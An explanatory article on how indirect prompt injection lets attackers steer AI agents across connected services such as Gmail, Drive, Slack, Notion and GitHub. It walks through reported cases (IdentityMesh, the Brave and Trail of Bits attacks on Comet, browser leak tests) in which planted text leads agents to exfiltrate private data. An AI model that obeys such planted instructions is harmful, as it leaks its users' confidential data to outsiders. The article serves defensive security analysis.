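# Prompt injection attacks that move through AI agents across cloud and SaaS services

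## How an AI agent comes to hold access to many services

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The term dates from September 2022, when the usual result was an embarrassing answer from a chatbot. The attack can do much more harm when the model runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Companies now connect agents to mail, file storage, chat, source code and cloud accounts. Many of these services are SaaS applications, which a vendor runs and customers use over the internet, such as Salesforce or Notion. An attacker who takes control of a connected agent, or steals the credentials it uses,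 can pivot, which means using access to one service to reach another.

### Connecting mail, files and chat

An AI agent gradually gains access to many services through routine office setup. An employee whose company has a team plan for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, may want it to work with her mail, files and chat. Each service needs a connector, an integration that lets an agent read from or act in that service. According to Anthropic's help page on connectors, an owner of the company account first enables each connector for the organisation, which does not by itself give anyone access. The employee then picks Gmail from a list and clicks to connect it.

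When an employee connects an AI assistant to Gmail, her browser opens a Google page that lists the permissions the assistant wants, and she approves them. Google then returns a temporary code, which is exchanged for two credentials, according to *Is it safe to connect Claude to Gmail?*, a guide from Composio, a company that sells agent integrations. The access token lets software act in a service for the user, but it expires soon. The refresh token lasts longer and is used to get a new access token whenever the old one expires, so the employee doesn't have to log in again.

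This procedure is OAuth, the common standard for giving software access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2023), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, points out that owners who shared their password with several applications could cut off one only by changing the password, which cut off all of them. An access token instead gives access for a specific period and within a specific scope, which is the list of actions the token permits, such as reading files but not changing them.

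The employee then connects Google Drive and Slack the same way. The platform now has working credentials for her mail, files and chat, issued by two different companies. According to Anthropic's terms for connector users, these credentials go into an encrypted "token vault", and Claude's services retrieve them automatically when a request needs them. Extensions that run on her own computer store their credentials on that computer instead. Once an app is connected, Claude can use it in a conversation when it seems to fit the request, even if she doesn't mention the app.

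Anthropic says Claude's access to a user's Google accounts mirrors the user's own, so Claude cannot open anything the user could not already open. This restricts Claude less in a company that shares folders freely, where most people can open far more than they ever look at. Claude requests the scopes that a connector lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests whatever scopes the authorization server publishes, which Anthropic says "may be broader than the connector strictly needs". What a connector is allowed to do with this access varies by product and plan.

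### Credentials without a consent screen

Many connections don't require the employee's approval. An administrator can authorise a connector once for the whole organisation, and staff get access when they first log in. A company can also build its own connector that authenticates with an API key, a fixed secret string that a program sends with every request. Everyone who uses that connector then has whatever access the key grants, regardless of what their own account allows.

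Google's cloud also has service accounts, identities that belong to programs instead of people. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Tag, a version of the assistant that works in shared workspaces and channels, explain how to connect one to a company's mail and files. The administrator turns on domain-wide delegation, a Google setting that lets the service account act for users across the company's domain, and lists the scopes it may use. An administrator who leaves the scope field empty has to authorise a single general cloud scope instead. The first credential added for a service works in every workspace and channel as soon as it is saved, unless the administrator narrows it beforehand. With an ordinary Google sign-in, according to a companion guide from Anthropic, the connector can reach only what that one account can see.

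An agent that runs inside a cloud such as Amazon Web Services usually gets its access from an execution role, the cloud identity it runs under. An administrator attaches permissions to the role, and the cloud provider supplies temporary credentials to any program that runs under it. The agent's access is not limited by any employee's own permissions. The agent always has all of the role's permissions, including those its current task doesn't need.

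### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Until recently, developers had to write separate code for each of these connections. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls this an M × N problem, because with M models and N data sources, every pair needs its own adapter. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in late 2024, lets each side implement a single interface, so the work grows roughly with M + N. MCP's introductory page compares it to a USB-C port.

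MCP has three parts. The host is the application that the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host contains a client, which communicates using the protocol. A server wraps an outside service and offers its data to read ("resources"), its ready-made templates ("prompts") and its actions ("tools"). The model outputs a request for a tool, and the host checks the request and passes it along, so the model never connects to a data source itself. Gaire and colleagues note that a client can connect to several servers at once and present everything they offer as one list. The employee's agent may therefore see reading a message, searching a folder and posting to a channel in the same list, with nothing to mark that they belong to different companies.

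The standard has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's connector directory.

MCP's current rules include some measures to keep credentials separate. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, but an internet-facing server that uses it must accept only tokens issued for itself, and the client must name the intended server whenever it requests a token. The change list from Model Context Protocol (2026) records that the July 2026 revision also clarified that clients must store credentials under the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another. A token for the file server should therefore be useless at the chat server. The rules do not separate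 content in the same way. Text from an email and text from a file reach the same model, which can act in both services, so an attack can move from one to the other even when each token is used only where it is valid.

Under MCP's rules, servers that run on the user's own machine take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on that computer, which other software running for the same user can often read. The permissions attached to a token, called scopes, also accumulate. When a token lacks a permission that an operation needs, the server returns an error naming what is missing, and the client should then request a new token that covers the missing scope plus everything it had requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says this is because agent tasks may span multiple systems, run for a long time and need more privileges as new information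 turns up. Dropping old scopes would break such a task halfway, but keeping them means that a connection that began with permission to read one folder can gain much broader access over time.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from data

When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the host assembles one text from the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, her request, and the body of every message the mail connector returned. The model continues that text with either a summary for her to read or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the host runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

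Anyone can email her, so anyone can write part of that text. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because it reads the text on its own.

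Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces many older security flaws like this one to the mixing of data with commands. In a buffer overflow, overlong data ends up running as program code. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

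David C, a technical director at the Centre, argues that such a cure cannot be applied to language models. A database processes commands differently from data, whereas a model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, or running a detector over that text, but these measures all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should plan for the failures that remain.

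This argument rests on how the models work, and the record so far gives little support to the hope that better training will make it moot in practice. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published in June 2025 by the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" (Willison, 2025), lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown data theft by this method. Three of them (Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's MCP server and GitLab's Duo chatbot) were shown to be vulnerable within a few weeks. Vendors promptly fixed nearly all of the products, usually by closing the path through which the data left, but the models mostly remained prone to following planted text. Willison also stresses that models do not behave identically each time, so a defence that works in one trial may fail in the next, and an attacker can keep rephrasing the attack.

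### The confused deputy

Suppose the hidden text in one of those mails tells the agent to find a confidential contract in the employee's files and send it to an outside address, and the agent complies. Gmail has already received a request to read messages, which came from an application she approved and used a valid token within its scope. Drive then receives a search and a download request that pass the same checks. If the agent is allowed to send mail, Gmail next receives a normal request to send. The employee could have asked for each of these actions herself.

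A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In ordinary software, programmers can usually fix this by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable record of who is speaking. The services an agent uses can't make the check for it. No single service has grounds to refuse, because the only suspicious fact is that a stranger's email caused a search of the company's files, and that is visible, if anywhere, on the agent platform. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI companies, attributes part of the problem to identity standards. OAuth and related standards assume that an application behaves predictably and acts for one authenticated party. An agent that has just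 read a hostile email is in effect acting for both its user and the attacker.

### Steering the agent, or taking its credentials

In the contract example, the attacker never handled a credential. The attacker only directed the agent, which acted with its own access from the platform's servers. Such an attack takes little effort to attempt, but it works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions and the agent has a suitable tool for every step.

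An attacker can also steal the agent's tokens directly, without manipulating the model. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies the "bearer" token, the kind MCP uses, which anyone who possesses it can use without proving any connection to the employee or the agent platform. Tokens can leak at either end of a connection, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns of theft both from the client's storage and from a server's caches and logs. A platform that stores tokens for thousands of customers is an attractive target. The token's scope, its lifetime, and how quickly someone revokes it limit what a thief can do. Deleting a token from the agent platform does not disable a stolen copy; the service that issued the token has to stop accepting it.

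Defenders see different traces from a steered agent and a stolen token. A steered agent's requests come from the usual application and network address, while an attacker with a stolen token sends valid requests from somewhere new that don't correspond to any prompt or model output. Many attacks combine the two methods, for instance by steering an agent into revealing a cloud key that the attacker then uses from another machine.

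### Willison's three conditions

According to Willison, a setup like the employee's puts data at risk from steering when the agent has three capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch private data, and send it to the attacker. Defenders say that untrusted content comes in through an entry point, a place where an outsider can put text that the agent will read, and that stolen data leaves through an exit channel, any action that can send data to a place the attacker can read.

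Entry points and exit channels are easy to overlook. A mailbox is an entry point because anyone can send email to it. Besides tools that send messages, exit channels include tools that load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, because the address can carry data out. Sometimes a single connector provides an entry point, access to private data, and an exit channel. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone may file, access private repositories, and create pull requests that others could see.

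More often, the conditions are met by several connectors together. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A file connector that only reads private documents may be harmless alone, and so may a web browser without access to private data. An agent connected to both meets all the conditions, even though neither connector has changed and neither vendor did anything wrong. Each vendor is also badly placed to help because it controls only its own connector.

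The test covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or alter a payment record does not need an exit channel. The test also helps little against token theft, because the thief can read the data directly without using the agent's exit channel.

### A seven-stage model and 36 cases

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and colleagues, January 2026) gives a fuller description of attacks that run through several steps. It uses the term "promptware" for an injected prompt that behaves like malicious software, and divides the course of such an attack into seven stages, modelled on the "kill chains" that security teams use for conventional intrusions. The paper applies this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The right-hand column below is a count from its incident table.

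| Stage | What happens | Cases, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious instructions enter the text the model is processing | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model sets aside a restriction from its training or its operator (jailbreaking) | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt has the model find out which files, tools and agents are in reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions, in stored content or in the agent's memory | 17 |
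| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching fresh instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to further agents, users, applications or systems | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data, moved money or running code | 36 |

The paper does not claim that every attack passes through all seven stages, or in this order, and no case in the table has more than five. It reports at least 21 attacks that span four or more stages in the abstract, but fifteen in the introduction. The table lists 22, thirteen with four stages and nine with five. Fifteen is the number for 2025 and 2026 alone.

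I would not lean on the 22 too heavily.

The scheme counts a hostile email as persistent if it simply sits in the mailbox until the assistant retrieves it, and five of the 22 attacks would drop to three stages if this did not count. The sample also consists of prominent cases, mostly demonstrations by researchers, so the rise from no four-stage attacks in 2023 to seven in 2024 and fifteen since then reflects what people tried and published, not how often such attacks occur.

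Lateral movement is the stage closest to a pivot. Brodt and colleagues define it as the spread of promptware from its point of entry to additional agents, users, applications or systems. On a single device, one compromised agent may trigger another, or an assistant may use its permissions to open other applications. Between devices, a prompt may make the model copy it into outgoing email that other people's assistants will read, or one application may store poisoned text that another later reads. The definition largely excludes stolen tokens, contrasting promptware with older malware that moves by stealing credentials. AgentFlayer, an attack on the coding tool Cursor through a ticket in the project tracker Jira, is a borderline case because its entry ends with the theft of credentials, and any later use of them would be a different kind of intrusion.

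Of the eleven cases with lateral movement, three date from 2024 and eight from 2025 or later. Four abused permissions the agent already had. In one of these, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate household devices. Two used prompts that replicate themselves. Four others spread between cooperating agents, through a software supply chain, along a processing pipeline or through code repositories. Only IdentityMesh, which started from a GitHub issue and ended with data leaving Gmail, is labelled as movement across applications.

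## A support ticket that reaches Notion, Slack, GitHub and Gmail

Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, gave the name IdentityMesh to attacks in which text planted in one service leads an agent to act in several others. *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025), published on July 30, describes three scenarios involving a support employee, a custom-built support agent and an AI-powered web browser.

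### From a contact form to a public GitHub issue

The attacker sends a message through a company's public "Contact Us" form, and the company's software automatically turns it into a support ticket. Lea, an employee who handles hundreds of tickets a day, tells her AI assistant to process the latest ones and prepare replies. The assistant opens the attacker's ticket and treats the instructions hidden in it as part of its task. It searches Lea's Notion workspaces for internal documents, copies conversations from her Slack channels, and publishes what it found in a new GitHub issue, where the attacker reads it. The assistant uses Lea's own access for every step, through MCP connections that authenticate with OAuth tokens or API keys. The attacker never logs in to anything, and according to Lasso doesn't need to know which systems the company uses.

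In another scenario, a development team has built its own agent with crew.ai, a toolkit for assembling agents. The agent reads each new ticket, looks up product information and alerts the right team in Slack. An attacker files a bug report asking for the alert to include a link, presented as an example of the bug. The agent posts the link to a company-wide channel. Staff now see a phishing or malware link from a tool they trust, though no data has left the company yet.

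The browser scenario uses Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has a built-in AI assistant that can read pages, click and type. The attacker opens a GitHub issue containing what look like troubleshooting steps. When a developer asks the assistant for help with the issue, it opens Gmail, reads her latest email, and posts it as a public comment on GitHub.

This pivot uses the developer's logged-in browser session, so it needs no connector or OAuth token. When she logs in to Gmail, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. The assistant works inside that browser, so Gmail treats its requests as hers. A mail connector might have permission only to read, but a session cookie has no scope restricting it, so the assistant can do whatever she could do on the site by hand.

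### Which attacks the researchers ran

Lanyado and colleagues write that they "uncovered and exploited" the weakness, but for the two support scenarios they name no model and give no success rate or record of a test. Both read as illustrations. The browser scenario is more specific and includes the planted text. Lasso Security's October follow-up, *The Rise of AI Browsers* (2025), mentions "controlled tests" in which a prompt planted in one SaaS platform made a browser agent carry out commands in another. It doesn't name the browser or the platforms. Hulme (2025), in *Emerging Agentic AI Security Vulnerabilities Expose Enterprise Systems to Widespread Identity-based Attacks*, quotes Lanyado at length but says only that the team "described" how such browsers can be exploited. Lasso probably ran some version of the browser attack and only described the two support scenarios.

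In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrate the browser route in more detail. They report an attack on Comet that their employer Brave, which makes a competing browser, found in July 2025. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet's assistant to summarize the page, it looked up her email address in her Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code in a reply on Reddit. An attacker could then have taken over her Perplexity account.

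Perplexity had already paid the security firm Trail of Bits to test for the same weakness. The firm audited Comet in April 2025, before the browser launched. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that sent a user's Gmail messages to the testers' server after the user asked for a summary of the testers' page.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leak private data onto a public page. They had each agent do a task on an imitation website containing private information, then a routine task on a second page with planted instructions. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. Comet leaked data from email to GitHub in two of three runs with each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).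 OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, also did so in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate. BrowserOS, an open-source browser that the researchers could test automatically, leaked email data to saved copies of real GitHub pages in 63% to 96% of runs, depending on the model.

In these tests, the private email was already in the agent's history because the user had just asked for help with it. The tests show that agents will carry private text to a public page, while the Brave and Trail of Bits attacks show that an agent can also be led to fetch that text. None of this work tests Lea's chain through Notion, Slack and GitHub, which is inferred from similar agent behavior in other settings.

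### Why separate permissions do not stop the combined flow

Every call Lea's assistant makes passes the service's checks, as it should, because reading tickets, searching Notion, reading Slack and filing GitHub issues are all part of her work. Her employer objects only to the combination, which puts internal documents in a public issue. GitHub can't enforce a rule against that because it receives a block of text with no indication that a paragraph came from Notion. Notion can't control a document after returning it to an authorised user.

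Giving the agent a separate token for each service does not prevent this attack, because the agent uses each token only at the service it is meant for. The text from Notion reaches GitHub when the model copies it into its request to create an issue. Lanyado told Hulme that an agent working this way "creates an unintended mesh of identities". That describes the effect well, although the credentials themselves remain separate.

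The same kind of leak can happen without an attacker. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes a finance chief who puts an agent in a Slack channel under his own credentials, which give it access to pay data and board papers. A junior analyst in the channel asks it about compensation. The agent is allowed to read the data and post in the channel, but its answer would reach people who aren't allowed to see the data. Wang and colleagues produced an accidental leak in BrowserOS by embedding one site's page inside another's and asking the agent for a summary in a text box. In every run, the agent copied data from the embedded page to the other site.

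Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems* notes that no shared identity provider (the system that confirms who a user is) enforces trust once an agent enters another organisation's system. A company therefore can't use one access system to set a rule for the whole flow. The remaining place for control is the agent platform, which can ask the user before data moves between services or track where the data came from.

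### Counting the paths

A security team can roughly estimate an agent's exposure by counting the routes an attacker could use to steal data. Suppose an agent can read three services that outsiders can write to and five that hold confidential data, and can send data out through two channels. Each route combines one entry point, one data source and one exit channel, so there are 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 possible routes. One service can appear in more than one group, as GitHub would if it held private code and also accepted public comments.

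Removing one exit channel leaves 3 × 5 × 1 = 15 paths, while removing one entry point leaves 20 and removing one confidential service leaves 24. Cutting from the shortest list therefore removes the most paths. An agent that reads outside text but has no access to confidential data has 3 × 0 × 2 = 0 paths. Adding one service to each group gives 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 paths, more than twice the original 30.

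The path count measures opportunities for attack and overstates the number of separate attacks needed, because one attack can use several paths. Lea's assistant had two paths, one from the ticket through Notion to GitHub and one from the ticket through Slack to GitHub, and a single ticket used both. The 30-path example has only six pairings of an entry point with an exit channel, and one planted message could try to collect data from all five confidential services and send it out together.

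The count also leaves out how likely the model is to comply. With GPT-5.4 running BrowserOS, Wang and colleagues found that private email leaked to saved copies of pages from X in 58% of runs and to Google Forms in 97%, yet both paths count equally. A low compliance rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an agent follows one planted message in a hundred, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who submits a hundred tickets has a 63% chance of at least one success.

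The count also doesn't reflect how valuable the data is, how often anyone asks the agent to open the attacker's text, or whether the agent needs approval before it sends anything. Like Willison's test, it covers only theft. If the team with the custom support agent disconnected its knowledge base and the agent held nothing else confidential, the count would fall to zero, even though the malicious link would still reach Slack.

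### Pynt's estimate for MCP servers

On the day Lasso published IdentityMesh, the API security company Pynt released *State of MCP Security*, which estimates that risk rises from 36% with two MCP servers to 52% with three and 92% with ten. Pynt (2025) examined 281 popular MCP setups and found that 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as file operations or calls to cloud applications, 13% processed input from untrusted sources, and 9% did both.

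Summaries in the style of *The Batch* can make such figures sound like measured attack rates, and Hulme reports the last figure as "a 92% probability of exploitation".

 Pynt's label means something weaker: it rated a setup "high risk" whenever both traits were present, whether or not anyone had attacked it successfully.

Pynt did not disclose its formula, as *MCP Poses Security Risks* notes, but a simple one reproduces its figures. If someone picks *n* servers at random, the chance that the set includes both untrusted input and a sensitive capability is

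P(n) = 1 − aⁿ − bⁿ + cⁿ

where *a* is the share of servers without untrusted input, *b* the share without a sensitive capability, and *c* the share with neither. The result depends on how the 9% relates to the other two groups.

| Servers | Pynt's figure | 9% counted on top of the 13% and 72% | 9% counted within the 13% and 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% | 33% |
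| 5 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 75% |

Pynt's figures match the formula at every point if the 9% of servers that have both traits are a separate group from the 13% and the 72% (*a* = 0.78, *b* = 0.19, *c* = 0.06). But Pynt's description suggests that the 13% and the 72% already include those servers (*a* = 0.87, *b* = 0.28, *c* = 0.24), which would make the risk for ten servers 75%. Either Pynt described its percentages poorly or its estimate is too high.

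The assumption of random choice matters more, because people connect servers to do a particular job. Someone who connects email and a code interpreter has both traits with two servers, while a developer who connects ten internal databases may have no untrusted input. Pynt demonstrated a few dangerous combinations, including an email that led an agent to run code and a Slack message that triggered terminal commands. These demonstrations show that such attacks can work, but not how often they would work in other setups.

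The estimated risk rises more slowly as servers are added, although Hulme writes that the risks "multiply exponentially". The second server adds 27 percentage points, while the sixth to tenth together add only 21. The estimate must level off because it is the chance that at least one dangerous combination exists, which can't exceed 100%. The number of paths has no such limit, so an agent that already has one dangerous combination can still become much more exposed as its owner connects more services.

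### A new vulnerability or an old one

All three scenarios fit the definition of a confused deputy, although Lasso Security calls IdentityMesh a "previously undocumented vulnerability class". Lasso's list of necessary conditions also closely matches the three that Willison published the month before. Trail of Bits had taken Gmail data through Comet three months earlier, but published the work later.

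Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares these attacks with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the visitor's cookie, so the other site accepts the request. In a similar way, Trail of Bits had browser agents retrieve personal data from logged-in sites and send it out in web addresses.

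Browsers have a defence called the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another website's pages. An attacker who forges a request can therefore make a site do something, but usually can't read the reply. A browser agent can read the reply and write it somewhere else. The attacker also no longer needs to write code for each target site, because they can direct the agent in ordinary language.

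IdentityMesh is therefore best understood as the confused deputy problem with a much wider reach and fewer working defences. A vendor's patch for one planted message or one browser command will not remove the weakness as long as the agent reads strangers' text and has access to private accounts.

### Perplexity's response and later browser tests

Lanyado and colleagues report no response from Perplexity, but the company has answered similar reports. Its security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work with Trail of Bits helped it "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave later found its own route into Gmail on July 25, 2025. Perplexity issued a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. Brave's tests on August 13 suggested that a further patch had worked, but after publishing on August 20, Brave found that Comet was still open to this kind of attack and reported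 the problem again. Perplexity's head of communications told reporters, "This vulnerability is fixed," according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

Perplexity has since added more general protections. The Decoder reports that Perplexity's BrowseSafe filter detects 91% of prompt injections. Comet now shows a record of the assistant's actions and asks permission before steps such as logging in or completing a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. Neither step occurs in Lasso's scenario, where the developer is already logged in to both sites. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented containment for Comet beyond measures against prompt injection, and reports that Comet proceeds autonomously once started.

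Some fixes limit what the agent can reach, so they hold even when an injection succeeds. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* reports that the security firm Zenity showed Comet could be steered into sending out files from the user's computer, and that an attacker could get at credentials in the password manager 1Password without exploiting any flaw in 1Password itself. After Zenity reported the file problem in October 2025, Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local files on its own, according to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. That block does not protect Gmail, which the assistant has to open to be useful. SecurityWeek reports that Perplexity has said it knows of no attacks aimed at Comet users.

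Other browsers share Comet's problem. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. They fully demonstrated cross-site data theft on ChatGPT Atlas, and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet would allow similar attacks if a prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and were safer. Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work.

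At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on the browser agents Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Callahan reports that the user only had to visit a compromised page and that some vendors declined to patch.

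## What ChatGPT and Claude connectors are allowed to do

Connectors give a company more controls than a browser assistant does, because the browser assistant works inside a logged-in session that no scope restricts. Each connector has a list of permissions, administrators can usually switch off individual actions, and the assistant can ask the user before it acts.

### What they can read, write and send

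Claude can use its Google connectors to do much of what an employee does by hand. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read Gmail, open attachments of up to about 12 MB, and send, reply to and forward messages. In Google Drive it can read, upload, move, trash and share files, and in Google Calendar it can create events and manage the attendee list. The ability to open attachments is recent. In an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic said Claude could see only their metadata. A stranger could now also use an attachment to deliver a prompt injection.

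The Microsoft 365 connector reads Outlook mail and calendars, Teams chats and channels, meeting transcripts, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. It is read-only until an administrator turns on its write tools. Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector* describes these tools, which let Claude send mail, change calendars, create and replace files, and post in Teams. When the security blog ad-cloud-sec reviewed the connector's permissions, it found none that allowed writing, but the current list includes eight that do. The blog also argued that the main risk was aggregation, because a single prompt can draw on mail, private chats, documents and transcripts together.

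OpenAI calls its connectors "apps". OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint, Box, Dropbox and Asana among the tools ChatGPT can read from and write to. Most apps fetch data on request. Some can also copy a company's content into a search index, which OpenAI updates every hour, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026). The index has its own settings, so an administrator who restricts an app's live actions may leave the indexed copy accessible.

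### Whose rights the assistant uses

Like Claude's personal connectors, ChatGPT's apps have the same access as the user, but changes to that access reach ChatGPT's indexed copies after a delay. Microsoft (2026), which sells a competing assistant, notes that ChatGPT's synced connectors apply SharePoint permissions as of the last sync.

Shared credentials are the main exception. Claude Tag connects to Google with its own account. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* warns that anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read whatever that account can access. Anthropic therefore recommends a dedicated account, which has no access until someone shares folders with it.

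### Who approves the connection and each action

According to Anthropic's course for administrators, an employee can use a connector only if an owner has approved it and included it in the employee's role, and the employee has personally signed in.

Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set turned on, and other new apps generally stay off until an administrator enables them. Some Microsoft actions also need consent from the company's Microsoft administrator, who may not be the ChatGPT administrator.

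Approval of individual actions is a separate matter. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- "Always ask" covers reading as well as writing.
- "Allow read actions" asks only before changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve minor actions itself.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer it in the standard workspace-wide menu, but it may be available for an individual app.

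OpenAI's whitepaper describes confirmation of external write actions as a requirement, which is stricter than these settings suggest.

By default, Claude asks before it sends mail or shares a file. In Auto mode it can do either without asking, unless an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the automated check "can miss risky actions". For each tool, an owner can choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and Anthropic says individual users cannot override these restrictions.

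### Permissions, entry points and exits by type of service

The mail, file and chat scopes in the table below are the Microsoft permissions that Anthropic lists. The Google cloud scope is the one Claude Tag requests when an administrator leaves the field empty. The other scopes are typical examples. The last two columns are inferred from how such services work, and each exit exists only if the agent has a tool for it.

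| Service | Typical scopes | What outsiders can write there | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and calendar | Mail.Read, Mail.Send, Calendars.ReadWrite | Messages, attachments, invitations | A sent or forwarded message, an automatic reply, an invitation to an outside attendee |
| Files | Files.Read.All, Sites.Read.All, Files.ReadWrite.All | Documents shared from outside, comments | Sharing with an outside address, or a copy in a folder outsiders can open |
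| Chat | Chat.Read, ChannelMessage.Read.All, ChannelMessage.Send | Messages from guests, text that other software posts | A post in a channel with outside members |
| Customer records | Read and edit contacts, cases and notes | Web forms, support tickets, product feedback | A reply to a customer, or a field that customers can see |
| Code | Read and write repositories, issues and pull requests | Public issues, comments, proposed changes | A public issue, comment or commit |
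| Data warehouse | Run queries on selected tables | Usually nothing directly, but tables may hold text from forms and reviews | An export to outside storage, or query results passed to another connector |
| Cloud account | Google's general cloud-platform scope, or an execution role | Uploaded files, text that ends up in logs | Storage made public, or a copy in another account |

Some actions can send data out of a company even though they don't look like messages. When Claude creates a calendar event, Microsoft 365 automatically sends the attendees an invitation, so the event's description can carry text out of the company. The write tools can also create inbox rules. Outlook rules can forward mail automatically, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's tool can create forwarding rules. Anthropic's list of Microsoft actions that Claude confirms with the user by default doesn't include inbox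 rules.

An agent with access to several of these services can carry data between them, as in the IdentityMesh scenarios. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* concludes the same about ChatGPT's connectors.

Data can also travel further than the service the user connected. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service to answer a request. A company that has reviewed only Anthropic and the connector's vendor may not know about that service.

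### The July 2026 study of connector changes

Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту*, a Russian news report of July 21, carries a headline saying that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors changed their permissions in six weeks. The original study found something broader. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%, changed in some way between mid-May and the end of June. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for such changes, counted many things besides permissions:

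| Kind of change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on connectors already live | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the endpoints they communicate over | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to write-capable | 12 |
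| Connectors with a new kind of interface | 8 |

Only 21 connectors, less than 1% of the sample, went from read-only to being able to write, 16 on ChatGPT and five on Claude. This count understates new write access because it excludes connectors that could already write and then gained more write tools. Dropbox, for example, grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. OpenAI flagged 196 of the new tools on existing ChatGPT connectors as destructive, a label for actions that can delete or overwrite data.

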